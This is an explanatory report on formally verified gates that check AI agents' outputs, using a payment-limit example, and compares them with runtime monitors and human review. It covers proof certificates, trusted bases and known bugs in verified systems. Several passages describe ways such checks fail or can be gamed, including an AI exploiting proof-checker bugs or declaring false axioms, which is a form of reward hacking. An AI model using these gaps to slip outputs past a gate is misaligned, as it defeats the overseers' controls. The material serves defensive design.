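# Verified gatekeepers for AI outputs, compared with runtime monitoring and human review

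## What is a verified gatekeeper, and what are the alternatives?

A verified gatekeeper is a program that lets an output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system take effect only after a trusted check has established that the output meets a rule written in logic or code. The output may be a payment, a command to a computer, a piece of software or a setting for a power grid. The main alternatives are runtime monitoring, in which a second program watches the AI system as it works and raises an alarm or intervenes, and human review, in which a person judges the output before or after it takes effect. In this report, a "gate" is any component that every output must pass and that blocks whatever it does not approve, and a "verified gate" is a gate that approves an output only if it passes a formal check.

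### One payment under three checks

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, pay its bills. The firm keeps a list of approved payees and allows at most £10,000 a day in total to payees not on it. By 3 p.m. the agent has sent £7,200 to unlisted payees. It now proposes to pay £3,500 to an unlisted plumbing company that the firm has never used.

A verified gate looks up the payee, does not find it on the list, adds £3,500 to £7,200 and blocks the payment because the total of £10,700 exceeds the limit. The invoice may be genuine and the leak urgent, but the gate does not take either into account.

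A trained monitor is a model fitted to past examples, in this case records of honest and fraudulent payments. It takes in the amount, the payee, the hour and the wording of the invoice, and returns a score for how suspicious the payment looks, say 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the firm has set the alarm to go off at 0.8, the payment goes through even though it breaks the firm's own limit.

An employee reads the request and the invoice, perhaps calls the site manager, and approves or refuses. She can find out whether a pipe has really burst, but she may not know that the day's total is already £7,200, or she may know and decide that the leak matters more.

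The next morning the agent proposes paying £2,000 to another new payee on a forged invoice. The gate approves the payment because the day's total is still zero and its rule doesn't check for fraud. The monitor might flag the account details, and the employee might remember that nobody ordered anything. The rule only limits how much the firm can lose in a day to payees outside the list.

### The parts of the gate and the terms for its errors

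*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the design its usual three parts: a specification, a world model and a verifier.

The **specification** is the formal rule that an output must satisfy. For the payment agent, it requires that each day's payments to payees outside the list L total no more than £10,000. In symbols, Σ amount(p) ≤ 10,000, where the sum is over that day's payments p with payee(p) ∉ L.

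The **world model** is a mathematical description of what an output would bring about. A payment order is only an instruction, and the firm cares about the money that leaves its account. Suppose the firm counts bank fees towards the limit and the bank charges up to £15 per transfer. If £7,200 has already been spent, an order for £2,790 brings the total to between £9,990 and £10,005. A gate that checks only the order's face value would pass it, but a gate that checks every outcome the model allows would reject it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as the difference between rules about inputs and outputs and rules about inputs and outcomes; only a world model makes the second kind possible. The model need not predict the fee exactly. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to sceptics of the approach, explains that a guarantee needs accuracy, and that a claim such as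 "at most £15" can be accurate without being exact.

The **verifier**, or checker, is the program that decides whether the output meets the specification. It can check a running total by doing the arithmetic itself. If a harder rule requires a long argument, whoever proposes the output can supply a **certificate**, which is a proof or other evidence that the verifier can check without trusting whoever made it. For an order of £2,700, the certificate might have three lines: the agent has spent £7,200, the order and its fee add at most £2,715, and the total is therefore at most £9,915.

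*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops a very similar scheme. In its running example, a travel agent's AI may commit at most €2,000 of a family's money, fees included. The AI must submit each booking with a proof that it stays within the budget in every case that the model of the booking tool allows. A program called the Airlock itself determines which statement needs proof, checks the proof, and makes the booking only if the proof is correct. The family sets no limit on individual payments, so the AI may choose their amounts and order. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold under stated assumptions, but they have not yet measured how well agents find such proofs in practice.

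A gate has **soundness** if every output it approves satisfies the specification, according to the world model. If the bank raises its fee to £40 and nobody updates the model, the gate can therefore approve an order that breaks the limit, and its proof will still be valid. A gate has **completeness** if, conversely, it approves every output that satisfies the specification. The payment gate lacks completeness because it refuses the £2,790 order even on a day when the bank would have charged no fee. Soundness alone is a poor measure of quality, since a gate that refuses everything is sound but useless.

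For some rules, no gate can be both sound and maximally permissive. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this for gates that must sort arbitrary programs by some non-trivial property of their behaviour. Any such gate will either let some dangerous programs run or block some safe ones. Adding up a few payments is much easier, and a gate for that task can have both properties if the fees are known. Even then, the properties are relative to the rule. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines a gate that admits exactly those actions that satisfy its encoded policy and a ceiling on risk. This gate is sound and maximally permissive by definition, but the paper warns that this does not make the policy itself complete.

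A check, even a sound gate, can make two kinds of error when judged by actual harm instead of by the rule. A **miss** is a harmful output that the check lets through, such as the £2,000 on the forged invoice. A **false alarm** is a harmless output that it stops or flags, such as the money for the plumber, if the firm really owed it.

### Testing some cases and proving all of them

The firm could test its gate by sending it ten thousand invented payments and checking the totals, but tests that send orders one at a time, however many the firm runs, will never expose a flaw that appears only when two orders arrive at the same instant. Suppose the software compares each of those two orders with the old total. If two £6,000 orders arrive together first thing in the morning, each passes against a total of zero, and £12,000 leaves the account.

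A proof covers every possible sequence of orders. Let S be the day's total so far, excluding fees. S starts the day at 0, which is within the limit. When an order for x pounds to a payee outside the list arrives, the gate either refuses it, which leaves S unchanged, or approves it, which it does only if S + x ≤ 10,000. If the total was within the limit before the order, it is therefore within the limit afterwards, and this holds for any number of orders of any size. The proof assumes that the gate handles orders one at a time, and an attempt to prove the same thing about the flawed software would fail at that step.

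Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the weakness of testing with a self-driving car. If the car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even that estimate is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. The estimate also assumes that road conditions stay the same, but other drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Testing is even less reliable against adversaries. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

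Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, contrasts evaluations with formal guarantees. An evaluation samples a model's answers to a finite set of questions. The guarantee he wants has the form "for every condition C in a family I, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p", where I may be infinite. Because p need not be zero, a rigorous guarantee can still allow for some accidents. The guarantee also covers only the conditions in I, which people have to choose.

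### Where the idea comes from

Dalrymple wrote that document as the thesis for a research programme at ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In it, he used "gatekeeper" to mean a safeguard that formally verifies proof certificates, which an advanced AI model could itself produce. He and sixteen co-authors published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* later in 2024.

The joint paper describes its approach as a family that includes earlier work. In 2020, Christian Szegedy proposed training a reasoning system by translating the mathematical literature into formal language. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues set out principles for verifying systems with AI components in 2022. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for systems with proofs of compliance that extend down to the hardware, and Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2024 that an AI could estimate the risk of harm with bounds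 that improve as it computes for longer. The paper also lists work by Jeannette Wing and Stuart Russell, and Dalrymple's own thesis. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge an older precursor, the proof-carrying code of the 1990s, in which a program comes with a proof of its safety that the recipient checks before running it.

Besides verified gatekeepers, the family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues describe includes guarantees that only bound the probability of harm, and estimates that approach a correct bound given enough computing time.

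### What separates the three checks

Three questions tell the checks apart: what standard the check applies, what evidence exists about its errors, and which outputs it covers.

| | Verified gate | Trained monitor | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A written formal rule | Patterns learned from examples, or a model's reading of instructions | Personal judgement, perhaps guided by a policy |
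| Evidence about errors | A proof that no breach of the rule passes, if the world model and the checker are right | Error rates measured on test cases | Error rates measured on test cases, where anyone has measured them |
| Coverage | Outputs for which someone can write a formal rule | Any output that the model can take as input | Any output that the person has the time and skill to judge |

The gate's main weakness is coverage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that provable enforcement needs a policy in a formal language, and that such policies typically cover a well-defined set of actions, such as calls to an operating system. "Do not share sensitive data" is not a formal policy, because what counts as sensitive depends on the context. If the payment agent also writes to the plumber to haggle over the bill, the £10,000 rule does not apply to the letter, but a monitor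 or an employee can at least read it. Review by an employee takes time, however, and Ciliberto and colleagues note that requiring a person to approve every action defeats much of the purpose of delegating the work.

In practice the categories overlap. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe a runtime monitor for agents that type commands into a computer. Its policy is written in Lean, a programming language that also supports theorem proving, so the policy's writers can prove that it meets chosen security requirements. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does, and applies the changes to the real file system only if the policy permits them. In one example, the agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and tries to upload the file again. Tether blocks the second upload,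 even though the command is identical to the first, because of what the agent did in between. The payment gate's decision similarly depends on what the agent has already spent. Sistla and colleagues call Tether a monitor, but it functions as a gate because it can block a command's changes before they take effect. It also raised false alarms on 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs in two sets of tests.

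The gate also depends on human judgement, since somebody chose the figure of £10,000 and decided who belongs on the list. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of the ARIA thesis, Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. A learned model can also supply part of the rule. Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model whose ratings both parties have agreed to accept. The proof establishes that the hotel has the required rating, but whether that rating reflects the hotel's quality depends on the model.

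### Verifying outputs and verifying weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Verifying the payment agent's weights would mean proving that it never proposes a payment that breaks the limit, whatever invoices and emails it receives. Verifying its outputs means checking each proposed payment as it comes.

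The gatekeeper approach checks outputs rather than the model itself, mainly because a payment order is much smaller than a modern network. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", even for a small model of a few billion parameters. Checking outputs also works when nobody understands how the model works internally. The check still holds if the firm replaces the agent or an attacker takes control of it, as long as every payment must still pass the gate.

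Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that a proof relative to a world model moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He is right that someone must show this, but the difficulty varies a great deal. For the payment rule, it means showing that the ledger is accurate and the table of fees is correct. For his own example, a proof that a machine will make only DNA that is safe for humans, he thinks it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

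Some proposals fall between the two. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis proposes that the gatekeeper verify a neural network specially trained to be easy to verify, before anyone deploys it. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) proposes having powerful networks write ordinary software together with a proof that it is correct, then deploying the software in place of the network. For the firm, this would mean that an AI writes a payment program once and a verifier checks the program before it handles any money.

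## How does the gate check an AI's output?

A small program can check the work of a very large AI because checking a proof usually takes far less effort than finding one. The AI can search for a proof by any method, and the gate only has to contain the checker because nobody has to trust that method.

### Finding and checking

The number 8,051 is not prime. One way to discover this is to divide it by each prime number in turn, but the first 22 attempts fail. Someone who already knows the factors can write "83 × 97" as a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, and anyone can check it with a single multiplication. The gap in difficulty between finding factors and checking them widens as numbers grow. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product in a reasonable time.

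A formal proof is much easier to check than to find. It is a list of lines, each of which must follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Whoever looks for the proof has many possible next lines at every point, and most of them lead nowhere. The checker only has to confirm that each line follows. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. People can therefore read the checker and need not understand the proof or the system that produced it.

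*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the standard mathematical model of this asymmetry, which goes back to Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin. A prover may take exponential time, where each extra symbol in the problem can double its work, for example. It produces a certificate of moderate length, which the verifier must check in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows much more slowly, for instance with the square of the problem's length. However, some true statements have only very long proofs, so the AI cannot prove them to a gate with a time limit.

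### Proof-carrying code

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University used this asymmetry to safely run code from untrusted sources. Their main example was the packet filter, a short program that picks out the network messages a user wants to see. It runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, for speed. A faulty or malicious filter there can crash the machine or take it over. Existing systems protected the kernel by interpreting the filter's instructions one at a time or by adding safety checks to its code, but both slowed the filter down.

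Necula and Lee had the kernel publish a safety policy for network packet filters. A filter could read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory, and could write only to the scratch area. The policy also forbade backward jumps in the code, which ensured that the filter would finish. The filter's author supplied the machine code together with a proof. The kernel computed a logical formula from the code, called the verification condition. If this formula is true, every run of the filter obeys the policy. The kernel then checked whether the proof established the formula. If it did, the kernel ran the filter at full speed with no further checks.

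Suppose a filter reads a port number whose position in the packet depends on the length of the header. The formula then requires the position to lie inside the packet, for every packet that could arrive. If the author has placed a comparison before the read, so that the filter stops when the position is too large, the proof can use that comparison. If the author has forgotten it, the read goes out of bounds for some packet, so the formula is false and has no valid proof.

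The kernel computes the formula from the code it is about to run, so an author cannot use a valid proof about a different, harmless program. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula normally changes too and the old proof fails. In the rare case where the old proof still fits, the altered code is also safe. The proof covers only memory access and termination, so a filter that discards every message the user wanted could still pass.

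Under the scheme, the author had to produce the proof, which was demanding. Necula and Lee later built a compiler that generated proofs of routine properties, such as memory safety, along with the code. An AI that can write proofs could in principle do the same for rules specific to one firm, such as a limit on payments.

### Certificates for a chain of payments

Suppose the payment agent has spent £7,000 of its £10,000 daily limit, and bank fees of up to £15 per transfer count towards that limit.

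Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, states the rules for an agent's actions as preconditions and postconditions, a technique from Hoare logic, which computer scientists have used to reason about programs since 1969. A precondition must hold before the action and a postcondition after it. Let S be the day's total before a payment, x the amount of the order and S′ the total afterwards. The firm's rule then becomes:

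- **Precondition:** S + x + 15 ≤ 10,000
- **Postcondition:** S + x ≤ S′ ≤ S + x + 15, and S′ ≤ 10,000

The agent proposes a payment of £4,000. The gate inserts the current total from its own ledger and gets the claim 7,000 + 4,000 + 15 ≤ 10,000, or 11,015 ≤ 10,000. The claim is false, and a sound proof system has no proofs of false claims, so even a far more capable AI could not supply a valid proof. The gate blocks the order. The agent then proposes £2,500, which changes the claim to 9,515 ≤ 10,000. The proof is one line of arithmetic, and the gate sends the money. The bank charges £12, which brings the total to £9,512 and satisfies the postcondition.

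In Koomullil's scheme, the software around the agent checks the precondition, carries out the action and then checks the postcondition. If the postcondition fails, the money has already gone, so the precondition has to guarantee the postcondition in advance. This guarantee depends on the world model. If the bank never charges more than £15, as the model assumes, the new total S′ is at most S + x + 15, which the precondition has limited to 10,000. The later check is still useful as a test of the model. A total of £9,530 would be within the limit, but it would show that the bank had charged £30, and the firm should stop relying on its table of fees.

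An action certificate records the action and its details, the state before and after, and three proofs: that the precondition held, that the postcondition held, and that this action leads from the one state to the other. A trajectory certificate covers a chain of actions. It contains an action certificate for every step and a proof that each step starts from the state in which the previous one ended. Continuing the example:

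| Step | Total before | Order | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £7,000 | £2,500 | 9,515 ≤ 10,000 | Paid, with a £12 fee |
| 2 | £9,512 | £300 | 9,827 ≤ 10,000 | Paid, with a £10 fee |
| 3 | £9,822 | £170 | 10,007 ≤ 10,000 is false | Blocked |

Without the proof that connects the steps, the agent could submit four orders for £2,500, each with a certificate that starts from £7,000. Each certificate would be correct on its own, but the day's total would reach £17,000 before fees.

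Koomullil tested a gate of this kind on an agent that managed files in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer. One of the gate's rules allowed at most five deletions. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, had refused to follow malicious instructions more than 95% of the time in a preliminary check, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe proposals directly into its runs. The gate blocked 12 of them, compared with 5 for a simple list of forbidden patterns. Of the 6 that passed the gate, 5 were deletions within the permitted number, and the gate stopped the sixth deletion in that sequence. The other was an attempt to move a recently changed file, which passed because the rule for moves had no condition about a file's age. The gate missed Koomullil's target of blocking 95%, although everything it let through satisfied the rules as written. It also blocked none of six legitimate deletions and similar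 actions, but the test was small.

### A proof with every output, or one proof for the gate

So far, each output has come with its own certificate, which a general-purpose proof checker examines. The alternative is to write a program that checks outputs without certificates, and to prove once, before anyone uses it, that it never approves a wrong output. For the payment agent, this program could be a function check(S, x) that returns "yes" only when S + x + 15 ≤ 10,000. The engineers would prove that for every S and x, if check(S, x) returns "yes" and the bank charges at most £15, the new total is at most £10,000. From then on, the agent would send orders without proofs.

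This kind of decision procedure is fast and doesn't depend on the AI's ability to write proofs. It is the better design for the payment limit, where the "proof" is only a sum. But it works only for rules that a program can check by direct calculation in an acceptable time, and changing the rule may require proving the theorem again.

Certificates are more useful when deciding whether an output is safe takes ingenuity. Suppose the AI submits a program that will pay the firm's bills for the next year, and the rule is that the program must never pay the same invoice twice. To prove this, someone has to find a property of the program's records that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out a second payment. Finding such a property can be very hard, but checking it is routine. With certificates, the AI has to find the property, and the same checker works for every rule. However,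 the gate can reject a safe output because the AI did not find a proof.

Some systems combine features of both designs. Koomullil requires preconditions that the Lean system can settle by calculation, so the AI does not need to search for a proof. The certificate is mainly for auditors, who can check it later without access to the model's weights or the text of its instructions. Proof-carrying code needs only one certificate per program, which covers every later run. With any of these designs, the guarantee fails if an error in the checker lets a bad proof through.

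### When no valid proof arrives

The gate's check ends when the gate accepts the proof, rejects it, or runs out of time before it has a valid proof.

Only an accepted proof establishes whether an output follows the rule. If the AI adds up its payments wrongly and writes 7,000 + 2,500 = 9,600 in its proof, the checker rejects the proof even though the payment is within the limit. If no proof arrives, the gate cannot tell whether the payment breaks the rule, the AI is bad at proofs, or the deadline was too short. If the gate approved outputs whenever time ran out, it would no longer be sound, and an attacker could get a forbidden payment through by attaching a proof too long for the checker to finish reading. So the gate has to block by default. The AI can then correct its proof or propose a different output.

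A slow check also worsens the problem of overlapping orders. A proof that assumes a total of £7,000 no longer applies if the total has reached £9,000 by the time the checker finishes, so the gate must check the claim against the total at the moment of payment.

Blocking is a safe default only if doing nothing is safe. A plumber's bill can usually wait until morning, but a moving car needs a controller at every moment. For systems like the car, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving an AI system only for a limited period, after which operations shut down or switch to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. A shorter period makes the proof easier because the proof has to cover fewer future events.

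The gate can sometimes release part of an output and block the rest. For written answers, Koomullil proposes splitting the text into separate claims, giving each a weight, and releasing the set with the greatest total weight that satisfies the constraints. A payments gate could work similarly. If the agent submitted orders for £1,500, £1,200 and £900 with £3,000 left, the gate could pay the first two and hold the third. That would be a bad idea if the £900 were for insurance on goods bought with the £1,500, so the rule would have to include such dependencies between orders.

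### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, appears to make a verified gate for programs impossible. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

The payment limit illustrates why. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for any program, whether it would ever pay out more than £10,000. For any program Q that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs Q and then pays out £11,000. The new program breaks the limit if and only if Q finishes. The algorithm could therefore tell whether each such Q finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

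The gate can work despite the theorem because it doesn't have to answer correctly for every program. It must avoid approving unsafe programs, but it may reject safe ones whenever necessary. The theorem doesn't apply to a single order of £2,500, which has no behaviour to predict, so the gate only has to compare the amount with a limit. If the output is a program, the gate checks whether the accompanying proof is valid, which an algorithm can always do by going through the proof line by line.

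Requiring a proof makes the gate incomplete, and the AI cannot fully remove this incompleteness, however clever it is. Suppose that every safe program had a proof of its safety in some sound proof system. One could then check any program by running it while searching through all possible proofs. If the program was unsafe, the run would eventually break the limit, and if it was safe, the search would eventually find the proof. This would correctly classify every program, which Rice's theorem rules out. So some safe programs have no proof in the system, and the gate will always reject them. *Pandora's Toolbox*, discussed above, establishes this trade-off for gates that sort arbitrary programs.

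The AI doesn't have to prove an arbitrary program safe, because it chooses which program to submit. In the example above, it can add a line just before the payment that checks whether the payment would take the total over the limit, and stops the program if so. The program is then safe whether or not Q finishes, and the proof is a few lines long. Necula and Lee's ban on backward jumps had a similar effect, because it kept filters from using loops and so guaranteed that they would finish. Rice's theorem doesn't determine how many useful outputs a gate will reject on a given task, which can only be learned from experience with that task.

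### Proofs, probability bounds and convergence

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a gate to use two kinds of guarantee that are weaker than a yes-or-no proof. The first is a sound upper bound on the probability of a breach. The second is an estimate of such a bound that becomes correct only in the limit.

A bound on a probability is useful when the world model contains chance. Suppose the firm has good grounds to assume that the probability of the bank mistakenly carrying out any given order twice is at most 1 in 100,000. A duplicate could push the total over the limit, so checking each order no longer guarantees that the total stays within it. The gate can still check every order as before and accept at most 100 orders a day. The probability that the bank duplicates any of that day's orders is then at most 100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 1,000. The bound is sound because the true probability,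 though it may be much lower, cannot be higher if the assumption holds.

A guarantee of convergence in the limit is weaker than one that holds after a finite time. For example, a tester might check the gate's software with random pairs of a running total and a new order, both in whole pounds up to £10,000. There are about 100 million such pairs. The tester would eventually try them all if it ran forever, but if it stops after an hour, the firm doesn't know how many pairs it has missed. If the tester also keeps count of the different pairs it has tried, it can report at the end of the hour that, say, 40 million remain.

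Dalrymple and colleagues place verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Results from improvised tests (1) or a standard set of tests (2) |
| 3–5 | Tests with randomly varied content (3), or an automated search for inputs that cause failures, without (4) or with (5) a view of the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever (6), concentrating first on likely failures (7) |
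| 8 | The same kind of search, with a formula for how much remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same as level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues regard levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, but their definition of a guaranteed safe system also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit. This difference matters for a gate because it has to decide about each payment at a particular moment, and an estimate whose error is unknown at that moment is little reason to approve. For formal proofs, they consider level 9 sufficient, since people can read the short program that checks the proof even when the proof itself is too long to read.

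### Models that prove their own answers

A gate that requires proofs is useful only if the AI can supply them. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trained models to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed, hand-written verifier. Its theory uses interactive proofs, in which the verifier can send the prover several rounds of questions, often chosen at random, before accepting or rejecting the answer.

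Their definitions separate the verifier's reliability from the model's. The verifier has soundness error s if, for every question and every wrong answer, it accepts with probability at most s. This must hold for every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code. The model has average success rate β if, on questions drawn from a given distribution, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β. The model therefore answers at least a fraction β − s of those questions correctly. For example, with β = 0.96 and s = 0.01, it answers at least 95% correctly.

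On questions unlike those in its training, the model may fail to prove anything, but the verifier is no more likely to accept a wrong answer. A benchmark score doesn't give users this protection, because a model that is right 98% of the time may still be wrong about the question at hand. The protection depends on the verifier carrying out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies the case where the verifier is a person, who may make mistakes.

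Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The proof is two more whole numbers, here 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Bézout's identity guarantees that any number that passes both tests is the greatest common divisor, so the soundness error is zero. Both tests are necessary. A claim of 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. A claim of 1 passes the division test but fails the other one, because adding and subtracting multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53.

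A small model, with 6.3 million parameters, was trained on examples of such proofs and tested on 1,000 new pairs of numbers. It gave the right answer 98.8% of the time but proved it only 60.3% of the time, so a gate would have blocked a correct answer in more than a third of cases. Further training that rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted raised the share of proved answers to 78.3%. Adding intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples instead worked better, and the model proved 96.0% of its answers. The same verifier was used throughout and could not accept a wrong answer. The task is far simpler than most things people want from AI, and each new task requires its own trained model.

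Cryptographic certificates can help when a full proof would be too long to check or would reveal private data. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes translating the rule into polynomials that equal zero if the rule holds and are positive if it does not. The claim a = b becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. "The payee is on the list or the total is within the limit" becomes a product, which is zero if either part is zero. The agent, or a program working with it, then attaches a short cryptographic proof that the result is zero. The gate can check this proof without repeating the calculation and, in some versions, without seeing the invoices or the ledger. Gabbay describes the method as a cryptographic analogue of proof-carrying code. Its soundness can be weaker, however, because many compact schemes are argument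 systems, which need to be sound only against provers with limited computing power (*State of the Art Report*, 2023, a survey of verified computation). The divisor test above is sound against any prover.

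## What has to be trusted for the proof to count?

When engineers call a program "guaranteed correct", they mean that a theorem about it holds, provided that certain other things are in order. For the payment gate, the theorem is that payments to unlisted payees never exceed £10,000 a day. The theorem is about a mathematical description of the gate, but a physical computer sends the payment orders to the bank. The gate's **trusted base** is everything that must be right for the theorem to apply to the actual payments. A fault in any of the following layers could let payments exceed the limit.

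| Layer | What has to be right | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a "proof" that 12,015 ≤ 10,000 |
| Axioms | They are consistent, and nobody has added an unjustified one | A proof assumes what it should establish |
| Translation into logic | The formula describes the program that will run | The formula uses unlimited whole numbers, but in the program a huge total wraps round to a negative one |
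| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code prescribes | The compiler drops the comparison with the limit |
| Operating system | It protects the gate's memory and files | Another program overwrites the day's total |
| Hardware | It carries out instructions as described | A faulty memory chip changes a digit of the total |
| Channel to the bank | Orders can reach the bank only through the gate | The agent has the bank password and sends an order itself |

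The written rule and the world model belong to the trusted base too, and either can be wrong while all the software works.

### The proof checker and its axioms

People and AI systems write formal proofs in programs called proof assistants. Most of these programs use a small core to check every step. This core is called the kernel, but it is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the assumptions behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. It notes that the prover used for seL4, Isabelle/HOL, keeps its trusted code small in this way. A separate small program can also check Isabelle's proofs.

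Kernels have still had bugs. The developers of Coq, a widely used proof assistant, keep a public list of bugs that once made it possible to prove a false statement. One such bug is enough to make a gate unreliable, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Anyone who can prove that 0 = 1 can also prove that 12,015 ≤ 10,000. Mathematicians rarely stumble on such a bug and don't want to exploit it. But if training rewards an AI whenever the checker accepts, as one stage of the training by Amit and colleagues did, the AI may find the bug through trial and error, and training will then reinforce its use.

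Axioms need a separate check. Lean lets an author declare any statement an axiom, so an AI could declare that its payment is within the limit and then "prove" the claim in one line. The kernel would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the axiom. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and a gate that uses Lean should compare this list with a short approved one and reject any proof that uses other axioms.

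The remaining possibility is that the standard axioms contradict one another. The seL4 team considers this very unlikely, and considers an error in Isabelle's check of their proof equally unlikely. They expect their assumptions about software and hardware to cause problems much sooner.

### From a proof about code to a running machine

seL4 is a microkernel, the minimal core of an operating system, which keeps programs apart and controls how they communicate. It had about 8,700 lines of C code when its developers completed, in 2009, a proof that this code behaves as its specification requires. Designing and writing the kernel took them about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries for proving things about programs of this kind, and it ran to some 200,000 lines. Early use of the kernel had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the work on verifying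 it began in earnest. Verification then found another 144.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. The seL4 team has since added an automatic check that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler on supported processors. They do have to trust the tools that perform the check, and the team considers two of them, Z3 and SONOLAR, to provide less assurance than Isabelle. A compiler fault would now go undetected only if the check also failed, which is much less likely than a compiler fault alone.

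The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code in the kernel's ARM version are correct. These lines handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to the hardware. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and it assumes that the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data, work as specified. For virtual memory, which gives each program its own view of the machine's memory, the team had to work out for itself which conditions to prove, and the prover could not detect a missing one.

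Devices are a more practical worry, because many network cards and disk controllers can write to memory without going through the processor, and one that writes to the wrong address could overwrite the kernel. The proof therefore assumes that such devices are absent or write only where they should, and their drivers need verification too. A payment gate on seL4 would need a verified driver for the network card that receives the invoices, or some other way to restrict the card's access to memory.

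seL4 also has a proof of confidentiality, which covers leaks through the kernel's own storage but not through timing. One program may learn another's secret from how long an operation takes. That doesn't matter for a spending limit, but it would for a gate that has to keep customer records inside the firm.

### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code and proof. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, compared the systems with one another, and ran them while a testing tool duplicated and reordered messages and made disk operations fail.

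The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. One specification was so incomplete that the researchers could switch off the protection against duplicate requests and the program would still pass verification. They searched specifically for bugs in the proved protocols and found none.

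Several of the shim bugs would be serious in a payment gate. Verdi used line breaks and spaces to separate commands but did not neutralise those characters inside the data, so a client could hide extra commands inside one. If the payment agent entered a payee's name that contained a line break followed by a second order, the gate would check one payment, but the software that passes it to the bank would read two. Another bug meant that if a temporary error kept a Verdi server from opening its saved records when it restarted after a crash, it treated the records as missing and answered as though nothing had happened before the crash. A payment gate with this flaw could restart at 3 p.m. with a total of zero and approve another £10,000. The proof that no approved order takes the total over the limit would still be valid, but the recorded total would be wrong.

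The worst of the tool bugs made IronFleet's verification accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The verifier reported the number of errors in one message and, if the prover had crashed, reported the crash in a second. The program that managed the process read only the first message. When the prover crashed before finding any errors, that message reported zero, and the program went on to build the software. IronFleet's own distribution caused such a crash because it included library files that were incompatible with the prover. The verifier's mathematical reasoning was not involved. A gate has the same weakness if it approves an output whenever the checker reports no errors, rather than requiring confirmation that the proof succeeded.

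Fonseca and colleagues attribute the protocols' clean record to redundancy. An error in proved code can survive only if the specification or the verifier also has an error that hides it, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a bug. They also sampled 555 bug reports from a single year for four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of the bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are larger, have more features and have far more users. Even so, all four had protocol bugs that year. Because the study covered only three verified systems, the result is better evidence about where to look for faults than about how many to expect.

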